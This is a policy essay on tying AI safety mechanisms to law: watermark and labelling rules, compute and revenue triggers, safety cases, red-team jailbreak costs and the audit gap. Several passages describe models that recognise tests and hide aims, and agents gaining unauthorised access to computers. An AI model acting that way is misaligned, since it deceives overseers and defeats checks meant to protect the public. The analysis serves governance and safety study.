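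The wider case for such measures predates today's models. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) observes that many approaches to AI risk focus on finding dangerous capabilities and changing how developers build and release AI systems. It proposes that society also learn to adapt through a repeated three-step cycle. The newsletter *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* makes a similar case, partly because safeguards are not compulsory and can fail.

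Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) makes resilience the centre of a research programme. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to stay widely available. If they are right, neither well-behaved models nor efforts to keep dangerous ones out of the wrong hands is a sufficient defence on its own. They favour a broad portfolio in which alignment, the effort to make AI pursue the aims its makers intend, is only one part, and they call resilience the most neglected part.

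They also think the speed of human and organisational change, more than progress in AI, will determine how fast society changes. They criticise people who expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle, and point out that some of the industry's harshest critics share this belief and so concentrate on slowing AI down. They also criticise people who want to protect existing institutions from any disruption. They see clinical trials as a bottleneck to improve, so if AI speeds up drug discovery, somebody should ask how to test drugs faster without reducing safety.

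The case for resilience is strongest against people who use AI as a tool. Such an attacker still has to buy materials, get past a login check or persuade a bank clerk, and each step gives defenders a chance to stop the attack. The case is weaker against an AI much cleverer than the defenders. Dynomight imagines dividing the population into isolated groups of five million to contain engineered viruses, and the AI responding with a virus that birds can carry. How much to rely on resilience therefore depends partly on whether the obstacles that slow people down would also slow such an AI. Kapoor and colleagues think the obstacles matter a great deal, but their view doesn't depend on resilience being the only defense.

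Outside defences also shift costs from AI companies to the organisations being protected. A hospital pays for backups and a bank for fraud checks, although neither built the model that made attacks cheaper. Only a law or a contract can make AI companies pay a share, and a law would have to be based on some evidence of how much their products add to the danger.

### A duty that nobody can measure

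Christiano's model also shows why law needs engineering. If a regulator can't tell a safe system from an unsafe one, *q* is close to zero, and even a huge penalty does little to deter anyone. The penalty may also fall on the wrong company.

Requiring a number isn't enough if it measures the wrong thing. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes a tool from the company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed highly accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. A law that required only the developer's own accuracy figure would have allowed the tool.

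Promises to governments have had a similar problem. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. The commitments included testing models with simulated attacks, sharing information about dangers, protecting unreleased model weights and reporting publicly on what models can do. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence from each company up to the end of 2024.

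The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The top six companies were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and each scored at least 60%. Scores were worst for protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. These included Meta and Nvidia, but also companies that mostly don't develop models and so had little to protect.

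Wang and colleagues scored what companies had disclosed, and most of the commitments contained no promise to disclose anything, so a company could score zero without breaking its word. A company might guard its weights very well and sensibly keep its methods secret, but outsiders can't distinguish it from one that does nothing. They also can't tell whether the commitments changed a high-scoring company's behaviour.

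Part of the trouble was vague wording. Companies committed to "empowering trust and safety teams", for instance, which might describe a team of three with a good budget or a team of 300 whose advice managers ignore. Wang and colleagues had to create their own criteria before they could score any company. They recommend that future commitments state what evidence would count as success, fit the kind of company making them, and include a way for the public to check whether they were met, such as a report after six months.

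### The White House accord of 2026

The next set of promises came on 29 September 2026, when President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". AI agents had recently broken into other organisations' computers. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) mentions a July incident in which many agents gained unauthorised access to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open AI models.

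Each company agreed to four layers of control. According to Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, which quotes most of the agreement's text, the companies will monitor their models for dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical threats, and ensure that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team will check that this monitoring works, and an external auditor will assess it independently. A committee of independent directors will receive the reports and ensure that the company fixes any problems.

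The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding", and its text says that turning the steps into law may make sense "over time". It also leaves open what an auditor should do. According to Kumari's *US AI accord*, it neither creates a common government-appointed auditor nor specifies a single way of testing.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies agreed on when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. The last column below compares each promise with what an outsider would need to know.

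| Layer | Agreed date | What the date leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Technical controls | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | How strict the standards are, and whether the controls meet them |
| Internal team | Form it by 31 December 2026 | Whether it can delay a release |
| External auditor | Hire one by 31 December 2026 | What it may examine, by what method, and when it must finish |
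| Board committee | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 | What happens if it finds a failure |

These promises are easier to check than those of 2023, because it is clear whether a company has hired an auditor by December 31. But they mostly require that a team, contract or meeting exist, so a company could keep them all and still have weak controls. Under the four layers, the auditors report to the company's board, not to a regulator or the public. They may also lack the access they need to check what the company tells them, a problem known as the audit gap.

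Engineers could make the promise about unintended access much more precise. Suppose a company gives an agent a list of the computers it may use for each task and logs every connection the agent makes. Any connection to a computer not on the list would count as an incident, and a rule could require fewer than one incident in 10,000 tasks. To show this with 95% confidence, the company would need about 30,000 test tasks in a row without an incident, provided the tasks resemble real ones and the agent doesn't behave differently when it recognises a test.

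Legislators or a regulator, not engineers, would have to decide whether one incident in 10,000 tasks is good enough. A company whose agents carry out ten million tasks a day could meet that limit and still have nearly 1,000 incidents daily. Legislators or the regulator might set a stricter limit for agents that can reach power stations. They can make these decisions sensibly only if somebody can count incidents.

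There is a reasonable case for starting with voluntary measures. Wang and colleagues note that such measures let companies try different approaches, and a law passed too early might fix a poor test in place for years. Cars, for example, had seat belts long before states required people to wear them. But a voluntary scheme produces useful lessons only if companies publish what they tried and how it went, and it doesn't bind companies that stay out. All six signatories are American, so the accord doesn't cover the developers of Chinese open-weight models.

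Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) also raises the question of whether the accord will reach the many companies that deploy models without training them. The law firm notes that regular meetings between competitors to set standards may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to control the pace of AI development. A statute could remove some of that risk by requiring measures that companies might hesitate to agree on among themselves. Congress is considering one, the FRONTIER Act, which includes many of the accord's principles, and some states already have binding rules.

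Existing law may give the accord a little force in the meantime. According to Baker Botts, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, is investigating several leading AI companies for possibly unfair or deceptive practices. A company that breaks a public promise could in principle face a claim that it deceived its customers. The claim would be easiest to prove where the promise is precise. If a company falsely told the public that it had hired an auditor by 31 December, the agency could show this from a contract or the lack of one. If it promised "robust" controls, its lawyers could dispute the meaning of the word for years.

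## In what ways can a safety mechanism be tied to the law?

A law can require "robust" controls only if someone has worked out how to measure robustness. That work is part of technical AI governance, and Reuel and colleagues describe three uses for it. It can show where people need a rule, for example when progress in AI video gives early warning of convincing fakes. It can help legislators choose between options, such as registration and disclosure. It can also provide ways to enforce a rule or comply with it.

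Their classification combines the four targets of governance (data, computing power, models and deployment) with six abilities governance requires: assessing AI systems, getting access to them, verifying claims about them, securing them, turning legal aims into technical requirements, and monitoring the field as a whole. For example, the combination of access and deployment includes the problem of studying user logs without compromising users' privacy. Some of these aims conflict, since giving more outsiders access to a model can make it harder to protect from theft.

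The European Union has delayed part of its AI Act because the technical standards and many of the national authorities weren't ready. The Act's duties on "high-risk" systems were due to apply from August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved them to December 2027 for uses such as sorting job applications, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

A mechanism can be tied to a rule in six ways:

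| Tie | A real rule |
|---|---|
| The law requires a mechanism | EU: companies must make the output of generative AI detectable by machine |
| A measurement triggers a duty | EU: a model trained with more than a set amount of computing power gets extra duties |
| A mechanism supplies evidence | China: a service that provides AI content without a visible label must keep logs for at least six months |
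| A running system reports | EU: developers of the most capable models must track serious incidents and report them |
| A mechanism enforces a limit automatically | EU: heavy lorries must carry devices that cap their speed |
| The law protects the mechanism or its testers | China: nobody may maliciously remove the labels on AI content |

The lorry rule is an example from outside AI because the AI equivalents, such as limits built into chips, are less settled. Evidence and reports depend on how much an outsider can check and on what happens after a failure. The other three ties already have detailed rules, and their weaknesses are easier to see.

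### Requiring a mechanism: marks on AI-generated content

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required companies that provide generative AI to mark the audio, images, video and text it produces, so that machines can detect them as artificial. The marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

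Article 50 doesn't name a technique, but a voluntary code of practice does. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026) explains that companies that sign the code must normally use both signed metadata and a watermark.

Metadata is a note stored in the file. The company records there that the content is AI-made and signs the record digitally, using software that computes a short fingerprint of the file and locks it with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if somebody has altered the file or the note. IPTC (2026), a standards body for news media, thinks C2PA is the only existing technology that fits the code's description.

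A watermark is embedded in the content itself. In an image, software can shift many pixels by amounts too small to see, in a pattern that a detector recognises. Text is harder to watermark because it has no pixels to adjust. One well-known method uses a secret key to divide the model's vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half, with a different division for each token, and makes the model slightly favour green. People writing without the key choose green tokens about half the time. A detector with the key counts the green tokens and calculates how likely that many would be by chance.

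Suppose 60% of the tokens in a watermarked text are green, and the detector flags any text with at least as many green tokens as a typical watermarked text of the same length. The table gives the share of unwatermarked texts it would flag by mistake. The last column assumes that someone has rewritten half of the watermarked text, which reduces the green share to 55%, and that the detector uses a threshold lowered to match.

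| Length in tokens | Ordinary texts flagged | Flagged if the bar allows for rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 18% |
| 200 | 0.3% | 9% |
| 1,000 | under one in a billion | 0.09% |

A teacher who checked 1,000 honest answers of 200 tokens would wrongly accuse about three students, and the same detection threshold would miss nearly half of the watermarked answers. The code therefore requires no watermark on texts under 200 tokens. It requires one on longer passages, even though detection is less reliable for text than for images. Companies may restrict the detector to verified experts, such as researchers and fact-checkers. Text in a chat window can't carry metadata, so the watermark is the only layer of marking there.

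China's rules, translated into English in AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), took effect earlier, on 1 September 2025. Services must add visible labels to many kinds of AI content and put a hidden label in the file's metadata, with the service's name or code and a reference number. The measures encourage watermarks but don't require them. Companies including DeepSeek and the video platform Douyin had put labelling measures in place by the time the rules began, according to Caixin Global (2025).

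The larger difference is who has to look for the marks. In China, a platform must check the metadata of what its users upload and add a visible notice. The notice identifies the content as AI-made if the hidden label is there, as possibly AI-made if the label is missing but the uploader says the content came from AI, and as suspected AI content if there is no label or statement from the uploader but the platform detects other traces of AI.

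Article 50 puts no such duty on platforms. It requires organisations to visibly label the deepfakes they publish, and any AI-written text on matters of public interest that no person has reviewed. The European Commission explains that the Act doesn't cover people who make deepfakes in their private lives and post them on social media. The only mark on those deepfakes may therefore be one that viewers can't see. The EU's code calls for sturdier marks, but a mark is more likely to reach the viewer under China's measures.

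### How marks fail

Marks often disappear by accident. A screenshot copies the picture but not the metadata. DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026) follows a typical piece of content from one tool to another and on to a website, and notes that any step may overwrite the metadata. Cropping, resizing or converting the file may also damage the watermark. Using both metadata and a watermark helps because the watermark may survive a screenshot that loses the metadata.

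Some AI-generated content never gets a watermark, because anyone who runs an open-weight model can usually delete the step that adds it, and criminals have good reason to do so. Some watermarks survive but go unread, because each company's detector recognises only that company's watermark. According to CEPIC's *European AI Office releases Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), fact-checkers have to upload an image to each company's system separately. Companies that signed the code must fix this by 2 February 2027, for example by adding to the content a public signpost that shows which detector to use.

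A mark is therefore good evidence that content is artificial, but a missing mark is weak evidence that it is real. Suppose half of the pictures on a website are AI-made and 60% of those still carry a readable mark. Of every 100 pictures, 50 are genuine, 30 are marked and 20 are AI-made but unmarked. A viewer who trusts all 70 unmarked pictures will be wrong about 20 of them, or 29%. If the marks lead viewers who were once suspicious of all pictures to trust the unmarked ones, they could make fraud easier.

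Forgery causes the opposite error. Someone trying to discredit a genuine photograph of a crime could add an AI mark to it. Signing the metadata makes this harder, because the forger would need a company's secret key, but a trivial edit with an AI tool might be enough to get the photograph marked. The law excludes standard editing from the duty to mark for this sort of reason, though DLA Piper points out that it is unclear what counts as standard editing.

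Requiring marks seems most useful against honest mistakes, such as a newspaper reprinting an AI image without knowing what it is. It does much less against fraud, because the culprit can pick a tool that doesn't mark its output. The duty also applies only "as far as this is technically feasible", so its strength depends on the available technology. CEPIC reports that no existing technique meets all four of the law's requirements, so a company that falls short can argue that nobody could do better.

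### Requiring a result instead of a technique

The EU took a different approach to sexual images. Since 2 December 2026, it has banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or sexual images of children. A general image generator isn't intended for this, so the ban applies to it only if it lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent such images and correct reported misuse. The images must also be a foreseeable and reproducible outcome that users can get "without requiring significant technical modification".

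The European Union lists possible safeguards in the preamble, including data cleaning, refusal training, content filters and abuse detection, but leaves the choice to the company. Safeguards count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. This standard should stay useful longer than a rule that names one kind of filter, because it rises when engineers invent a better one. It also creates a legal risk for companies that leave known weaknesses unfixed, as some companies in FAR.AI's tests did.

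Such a flexible standard gives lawyers more to dispute. Removing refusal training from an open-weight model is cheap and needs little skill, so a court may have to decide whether doing it is a "significant" modification. If it is, the developer can release a model whose safeguards anybody can remove within hours. Otherwise, the developer may have to remove the ability from the model itself, because a filter that users can delete wouldn't reliably prevent anything.

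### Triggers based on computing power

Many duties are too expensive to impose on everybody who trains a model, so a rule needs a way to pick out the dangerous models. The most common way is to count the arithmetic steps, known as floating-point operations, that computers perform during training. The AI Act, as passed in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer of such a model must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

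The count is simple:

operations = number of chips × operations per chip per second × seconds of training

A cluster of 10,000 chips that each sustain 10¹⁵ operations a second performs 10¹⁹ a second. It would reach the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about 12 days and 10²⁶ in about 116 days. President Biden's 2023 executive order used the higher threshold and required developers to tell the government about training runs above it until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

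Computing power has practical advantages as a trigger for legal duties. Developers can estimate it before they start training, so a duty can apply before a dangerous model exists. Training a large model is expensive, and the bills make a false figure easier to discover. A computing threshold also exempts universities and small companies without anyone having to examine their models. Models trained with more computing power have generally been more capable.

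The computation needed to train a model with a given ability keeps falling as developers find better training methods and data. If a dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ operations today, legislators set the threshold at 10²⁵ to leave a tenfold margin, and the requirement falls threefold a year, the margin will be gone in about two years.

| Years after the rule | Operations needed for the ability | Does the threshold catch it? |
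|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 × 10²⁵ | Yes, with a tenfold margin |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | Barely |
| 3 | 0.4 × 10²⁵ | No |

In general,

years the margin lasts = log(margin) ÷ log(yearly fall)

which is about 2.1 years here. A hundredfold margin would last only twice as long, and it would catch many more harmless models from the start. Meanwhile, chips get cheaper and ordinary developers train larger models, so a threshold that only a few companies crossed at first may soon cover dozens whose models are no longer remarkable. The same number becomes too high for the danger and too low for the industry. The Commission can change it without a new act of parliament, which helps only if somebody regularly checks whether it needs changing.

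A count of training operations also leaves out much of what makes a model capable. A developer can train a small model on the answers of a large one, or let a model use more computing power when it answers a question. A specialised model may be dangerous with far less training than a chatbot. Biden's order therefore set a threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousand times lower than its general threshold.

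Reuel and colleagues note that developers could also hide a training run by dividing it among several cloud accounts, providers or data centres, or by adding noise to disguise how it uses the chips. Nobody has a method for classifying computing jobs that reliably withstands these tactics and still protects the privacy of honest customers.

### Triggers based on ability or revenue

Tests of what a model can do measure the danger more directly than the computing power used to train it. A rule might require stronger safeguards once a model can help a novice with most of the steps in making a virus more dangerous, however much computing power its training took. Many safety frameworks already work this way, with the developer setting the threshold. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish frameworks that explain the thresholds they use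 to identify catastrophic abilities, but it doesn't set a common threshold.

The drawback of an ability threshold is that nobody can be sure a model has crossed it until after training, when the company has already spent its money and wants to release the product. Testers who choose poor questions may also miss an ability the model has, and the company has little reason to choose better ones if a high score brings expensive duties. A model that recognises the test may perform differently. Even two honest laboratories could reach different conclusions about the same model.

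Revenue is the easiest figure to verify, because companies already have accountants and auditors to work it out. Under the Californian law, a company is a large frontier developer if it has used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model and, together with its affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Counting affiliates stops a company from avoiding the classification by moving its laboratory into a subsidiary.

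A developer's revenue affects whether it can afford a duty, but has little to do with how dangerous its models are. A new company with $2 billion from investors and no customers could train a very capable model and avoid the law's duties for large developers. It would still have the lighter duties that apply to anyone who uses more than 10²⁶ operations in training.

| Trigger | When a regulator can know it | How a developer might avoid it | What it misses |
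|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Before training | Train a small model on a large one's answers | Efficient and specialised models |
| Tested ability | After training | Test weakly | Abilities that nobody tested for |
| Revenue | Once a year | Delay sales, or give the model away | Dangerous models that earn little |

A combination can do better than any of these alone. Suppose developers release 500 notable models a year and a thorough test costs $1 million. Testing them all would cost $500 million. If a computing threshold selects 20 models for testing and the results decide which duties apply, the thorough tests cost $20 million. The other 480 could get a cheap automated test, and any that score unexpectedly well could then get the thorough one. Most developers would face almost no burden, and there would be a reasonable chance of noticing a dangerous model trained with too little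 computing power to reach the threshold.

### Protecting the mechanism and the people who test it

Requiring a mechanism does little good if anyone may sell a tool that defeats it. China's measures forbid any person or organisation to maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide a label, or to supply tools for doing so. Article 50 of the EU AI Act has no such ban. Companies that sign the European code promise that their terms of use will forbid removing marks and that they won't market tools for removing them. A company that hasn't signed could sell a watermark remover without breaking the code, although other laws might apply.

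A ban on removing watermarks can also hinder research, because researchers test how well a watermark survives by trying to destroy it. The Chinese rule bans removing them "maliciously", which could exempt honest testers, but that depends on officials interpreting the word generously.

Safety testing in general has the same problem. People who jailbreak a chatbot to find its weaknesses may break the terms of use, and the company can close their accounts or sue. They may also break laws against computer misuse. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. The policy covers research into flaws that let intruders in, but it's less clear that it covers research showing that a chatbot gives dangerous advice or treats Black users worse. It also doesn't stop a company from suing.

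A safe harbour is a promise, in law or from a company, that testers who follow certain rules won't be penalised for their testing. The rules usually concern conduct, such as reporting a flaw privately first, taking no more data than necessary and allowing time for a repair. Conduct is a better basis than motive because a court can check it afterwards, and a criminal posing as a researcher would rarely report the flaw.

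Testers need legal protection most where the output itself is illegal. Testing whether an image generator can make sexual images of children may require making such an image, which is normally a serious crime. The new European ban doesn't apply where national law recognises a right to do this, and the European Union gives compliance testing as an example. Protection therefore depends on each country's law, and a tester in a country without a clear defence might reasonably refuse the work. Regulators would then have to rely on the developer's own claims.

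Whistleblower protection can help reveal facts that outside tests can't, such as a manager's decision to switch off a classifier because it annoyed customers. The AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower law to people who report breaches of the Act, including contractors. California protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents if they report a serious public danger, and large developers must give them an anonymous reporting channel.

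Each law leaves out people whom the other covers. The European protection depends on a breach of the rules, so it may not help an engineer who discovers a danger that no rule mentions. The Californian protection covers such dangers, but it doesn't protect contractors, or a salesperson who happens to see an email about one.

### What makes a tie work

Tying a safety mechanism to the law works best when the law relies on a quantity that regulators can measure, that developers can't easily game, and that rises and falls with the harm. These requirements often conflict. The number of people killed in AI-assisted attacks tracks the harm perfectly, but regulators learn it too late to prevent the deaths. A technical specification is available at once, but companies have an incentive to design around it. Reuel and colleagues cite Nvidia's A800 chip, which complied with the American export controls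 of October 2022 and could still do complex AI work. It was a top seller in China until the US tightened the rules a year later.

The cost of getting past a model's safeguards, which FAR.AI estimated for four leading models, might meet all three requirements reasonably well. A rule could require that getting past the safeguards to obtain help with biological weapons cost at least, say, $100,000. Anyone can measure this cost by repeating FAR.AI's test, and raising it makes misuse harder for real attackers too.

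Developers could still meet the minimum by blocking only the attacks in a published test, so testers would need new attacks each time and would have to keep some secret. A company could also meet it by refusing every question about biology, so the rule would need to limit the share of harmless questions that the model refuses, measured with questions from working biologists.

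## How can a regulator check a safety claim?

A law could require that bypassing a model's safeguards cost at least $100,000, but someone would have to test whether it does. Regulators rarely run such tests themselves. They mostly rely on the company's own reports or on outsiders to whom the company has given access.

The claim "this model gives no serious help to attackers" starts with laboratory measurements. Testers might ask 50 novices to plan the steps of growing a virus, 25 with the model and 25 with only a search engine, and compare how far they get. The company interprets the result using its safety framework, which defines in advance how much help counts as serious and what the company will do about it. The company then publishes a report, and an outside auditor may examine the evidence. It is nearly always the company that decides whether to release the model.

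The claim can go wrong at any of these points. The framework may define "serious" too leniently. The report may give the novices' average score but omit that three of the 25 finished almost every step. That omission matters because one successful attacker is enough to start an epidemic. The auditor may receive the report but not the scores.

### A safety case, step by step

A safety case puts the whole argument in writing. It starts with one claim, splits it into smaller ones, and attaches evidence to each, so a critic can point to the exact place where the argument fails. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, worked through an example with an imaginary developer. Its chatbot would be dangerous without safeguards. The developer wants to show that, with them, the chatbot doesn't raise the expected harm of a certain kind above a threshold.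 The argument has three main claims:

1. The chatbot can add that much risk only by helping novices along one known path, such as making a particular virus.
2. While the safeguards work and the developer follows its own procedures, the added risk along that path stays below the threshold.
3. The safeguards will stay in place for as long as the chatbot is available.

A novice is someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend, and an attempt counts only if it takes more than two weeks. Experts use tests of the chatbot's abilities to judge whether novices are the main danger. The developer has to measure how much effort it takes to defeat the safeguards, because the rest of the argument depends on that effort.

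Experts write a set of harmful requests covering the steps for which a novice would need help. The developer pays a red team, people who attack the system on purpose, to get the chatbot to answer these requests. Each answer gets a score between 0, for no help, and 1, for an answer as useful as the chatbot would give without its safeguards. A curve for each attacker then shows how many requests they had completed after a given time.

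The curves are informative only if the red team is more skilled than real novices and wants to succeed. Clymer and colleagues suggest paying red teamers large sums for success and not hiring anyone who owns shares in the company. The developer also shouldn't train the chatbot on the red team's attacks, beyond the repairs it would make anyway, because the safeguards might then stop only these attackers.

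The developer tells the red team when it would have banned them and adds time to their score, because repeatedly closing their accounts would slow the test. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity check.

The developer can now estimate how much harm the safeguards prevent:

expected harm per year = *a* × *D* × *s*

where *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the harm from a successful one, and *s* is the average chance of success. That chance depends on how long attackers persist. An unguarded chatbot raises it, and safeguards lower it again by making attackers spend time on jailbreaks. If safeguards triple the time that each step takes, an attacker who persists for three months gets as far as he would have got in one month with an unguarded chatbot.

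The table shows how this works with invented figures.

| How long the attacker persists | Share of attackers | Chance of success without AI | With an unguarded chatbot | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| 3 months | 30% | 1% | 6% | 2% |
| 12 months | 10% | 5% | 20% | 8% |
| Average | | 0.8% | 5.0% | 1.4% |

With ten attempts a year, attackers would succeed 0.08 times a year without AI, 0.5 times with the unguarded chatbot and 0.14 times with the guarded one. The guarded chatbot therefore adds 0.06 successes a year, or about one every 17 years. If the threshold is 0.1 added successes a year, the developer may release it. With 20 attempts a year, however, the guarded chatbot would add 0.12 and exceed the threshold. Nobody can count the people planning such attacks, so the verdict may depend on an expert's guess at the number of attempts.

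Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, but argue that it is generally more helpful than no model. A regulator who disputes the conclusion can say which number it disputes. The calculation can also include defences outside the chatbot, such as DNA suppliers screening their orders, which would lower the chance of success in every column.

### What reopens the question after release

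Many more people attack a chatbot after its release, and one of them may publish a universal jailbreak. The hypothetical developer therefore keeps its red team working, pays outsiders who report jailbreaks, and buys jailbreaks on black markets. It updates its risk estimate with each new result. If the estimate is on course to exceed the threshold, the developer has one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access.

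To check whether a month is soon enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden collapse of all safeguards. With their example figures, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, because a novice needs a long time to turn answers into a weapon. This reasoning doesn't work for harm that an attacker can do in a day, such as some cyberattacks. Clymer and colleagues leave those cases as an open problem.

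Parts of the argument need new evidence in 2026. The novice in the example can spend up to $30,000, but FAR.AI's test showed only that a random search for a universal jailbreak on the best-defended models would cost more than $14,000, so the novice might be able to afford one. The claim that safeguards will stay in place assumes that only the developer can remove them, which is false for an open-weight model.

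The argument also assumes that the chatbot behaves the same way in tests as in use. Clymer and colleagues supported this partly by noting that language models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety tests. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, has since found reasons for doubt. Its *Notes* describe a November 2026 study that covered 19 tests of whether models behave well and 36 tests of what they can do. Recent models could increasingly tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake. Clymer and colleagues also argued that a model with aims of its own would be unlikely to want to help a novice make a weapon, and that reason still holds.

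Much of the evidence in the example is expert judgment, and the developer chooses the experts. A regulator would need its own experts, or at least the right to question the developer's.

### What the rules require before release

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires the largest developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of how they assessed catastrophic risk, what they found, and how far outside evaluators were involved. They may redact trade secrets but must keep the unredacted version for five years. The state can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, including for breaking its own framework.

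SB 53 doesn't require a company to use outside evaluators. Since it sets no common threshold, two companies could lawfully report opposite conclusions from the same test result. The law's fines discourage companies from lying about a test, but not from choosing an easy one.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and goes further by requiring large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. An annual audit works well for checking whether a company follows its framework, but less well for checking a claim about one model, because a company that releases a model every two months will release several between audits.

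The EU requires developers to test the most capable general-purpose models with up-to-date methods, including simulated attacks. The voluntary code of practice for these models is more specific. Companies that sign it must write a safety framework and send a report on each model to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, by the time the model is released. The report must explain why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable, so it is the closest thing in these rules to a safety case. Signatories must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. Companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the law.

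The United States has only a voluntary check at the federal level. Under an executive order of 2 June 2026, developers can let the government preview a model for up to 30 days before release. Thirty days is long enough to attack the safeguards thoroughly, since experts at the UK AI Security Institute needed only hours to get past those of a well-defended system. It may be too short to check a claim that requires interviews and internal records. The bigger weakness is that a company can decline the preview, and it has most reason to decline when it expects a bad result.

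California and the EU both let a company release a model before an official agrees with the company's safety claim. A regulator who doubts the claim has to act after the release, using whatever evidence the company was required to keep or hand over.

### The audit gap

Even a regulator with the right to ask for evidence may find that the available tests can't settle the claim. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, call the distance between the access that a rule presumes and the access that independent checkers have the "audit gap". They use five levels of access:

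| Level | What a checker can see |
|---|---|
| Behavioural | The model's answers to the checker's questions |
| Outside-the-box | Documents about the model as well, such as a description of its training |
| Grey-box | Some of the model's internal computations, under a confidentiality agreement or in a secure facility |
| White-box | All the weights, the training data and the training process |
| State-embedded | Whatever officials with legal powers can demand |

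Seth and Sankarapu applied this scale to 21 instruments, including laws, voluntary codes and the companies' own frameworks. For each, they compared the level of access needed to produce the evidence it accepts with the access independent testers routinely had under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025. They coded an instrument green if testers already had enough access, amber if special arrangements could provide it, and red if testers would need access or tools that they don't use at scale.

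The table has three red rows, 16 amber ones, one that is part green and part amber, and one without a colour, for a United Nations resolution. The red rows are a group of EU duties on high-risk systems, SB 53, and SB 1047, a stricter Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The part-green row, the best result, is Singapore's AI Verify, a set of tests and questions mostly about things a tester can measure from outside, such as bias or resistance to specified inputs.

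The paper's main argument is that good behaviour in tests can't prove that a model has no hidden aim. Suppose one model aims only to help its users, and another has a secret aim but recognises tests and behaves well in them. Both produce the same record, so more tests of the same kind wouldn't distinguish them.

Tests can still be evidence. Suppose experts think there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden aim, and the tests would expose nine out of ten models that had one. If the model passes, the chance falls to about 1%. But if a model with a hidden aim would recognise every test and hide the aim, the chance stays at 10% after a pass. A regulator usually doesn't know which case applies, and METR has found that models increasingly recognise tests, which makes the second case more likely.

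Hidden aims matter less for the claim that a model gives no serious help to attackers. That claim is mostly about what people can make the model do, which testers can check by attacking it. Hidden aims affect this check only if the model deliberately does badly when testers measure its abilities. The claim that a model won't try to escape supervision depends entirely on whether it has hidden aims.

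### Objections to the audit gap

Tests and safety cases, which aviation and medicine rely on, might also be enough for some claims about AI. Seth and Sankarapu agree that tests are often adequate for claims such as "this model can't do X" or "this model treats these groups equally". They don't think this extends to claims about hidden aims, because engineers understand fairly well how an aircraft can fail and physics limits what it can do, while nobody knows of comparable limits for a frontier model.

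A company can also design controls, such as a sandbox and a second model that checks each action, so that even a model with bad aims can do little damage. The regulator then has to check only the controls, rather than the model's aims. Seth and Sankarapu see controls as a complement to their own approach, because they address a different question. Controls may be the more practical option for a regulator, since people can test a sandbox by trying to break out of it.

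The coding is also open to dispute. Seth and Sankarapu write that the same kind of evidence, behaviour plus documents, is acceptable under SB 53 and the EU's duties for the most capable models, yet they code the Californian law red and the European duties amber. They mistakenly treat SB 53 as having no civil penalties, and they once count four red rows where their table has three. They checked only four of the 21 rows against the original legal texts, and acknowledge that deciding what testers *should* be able to see is partly a value judgment.

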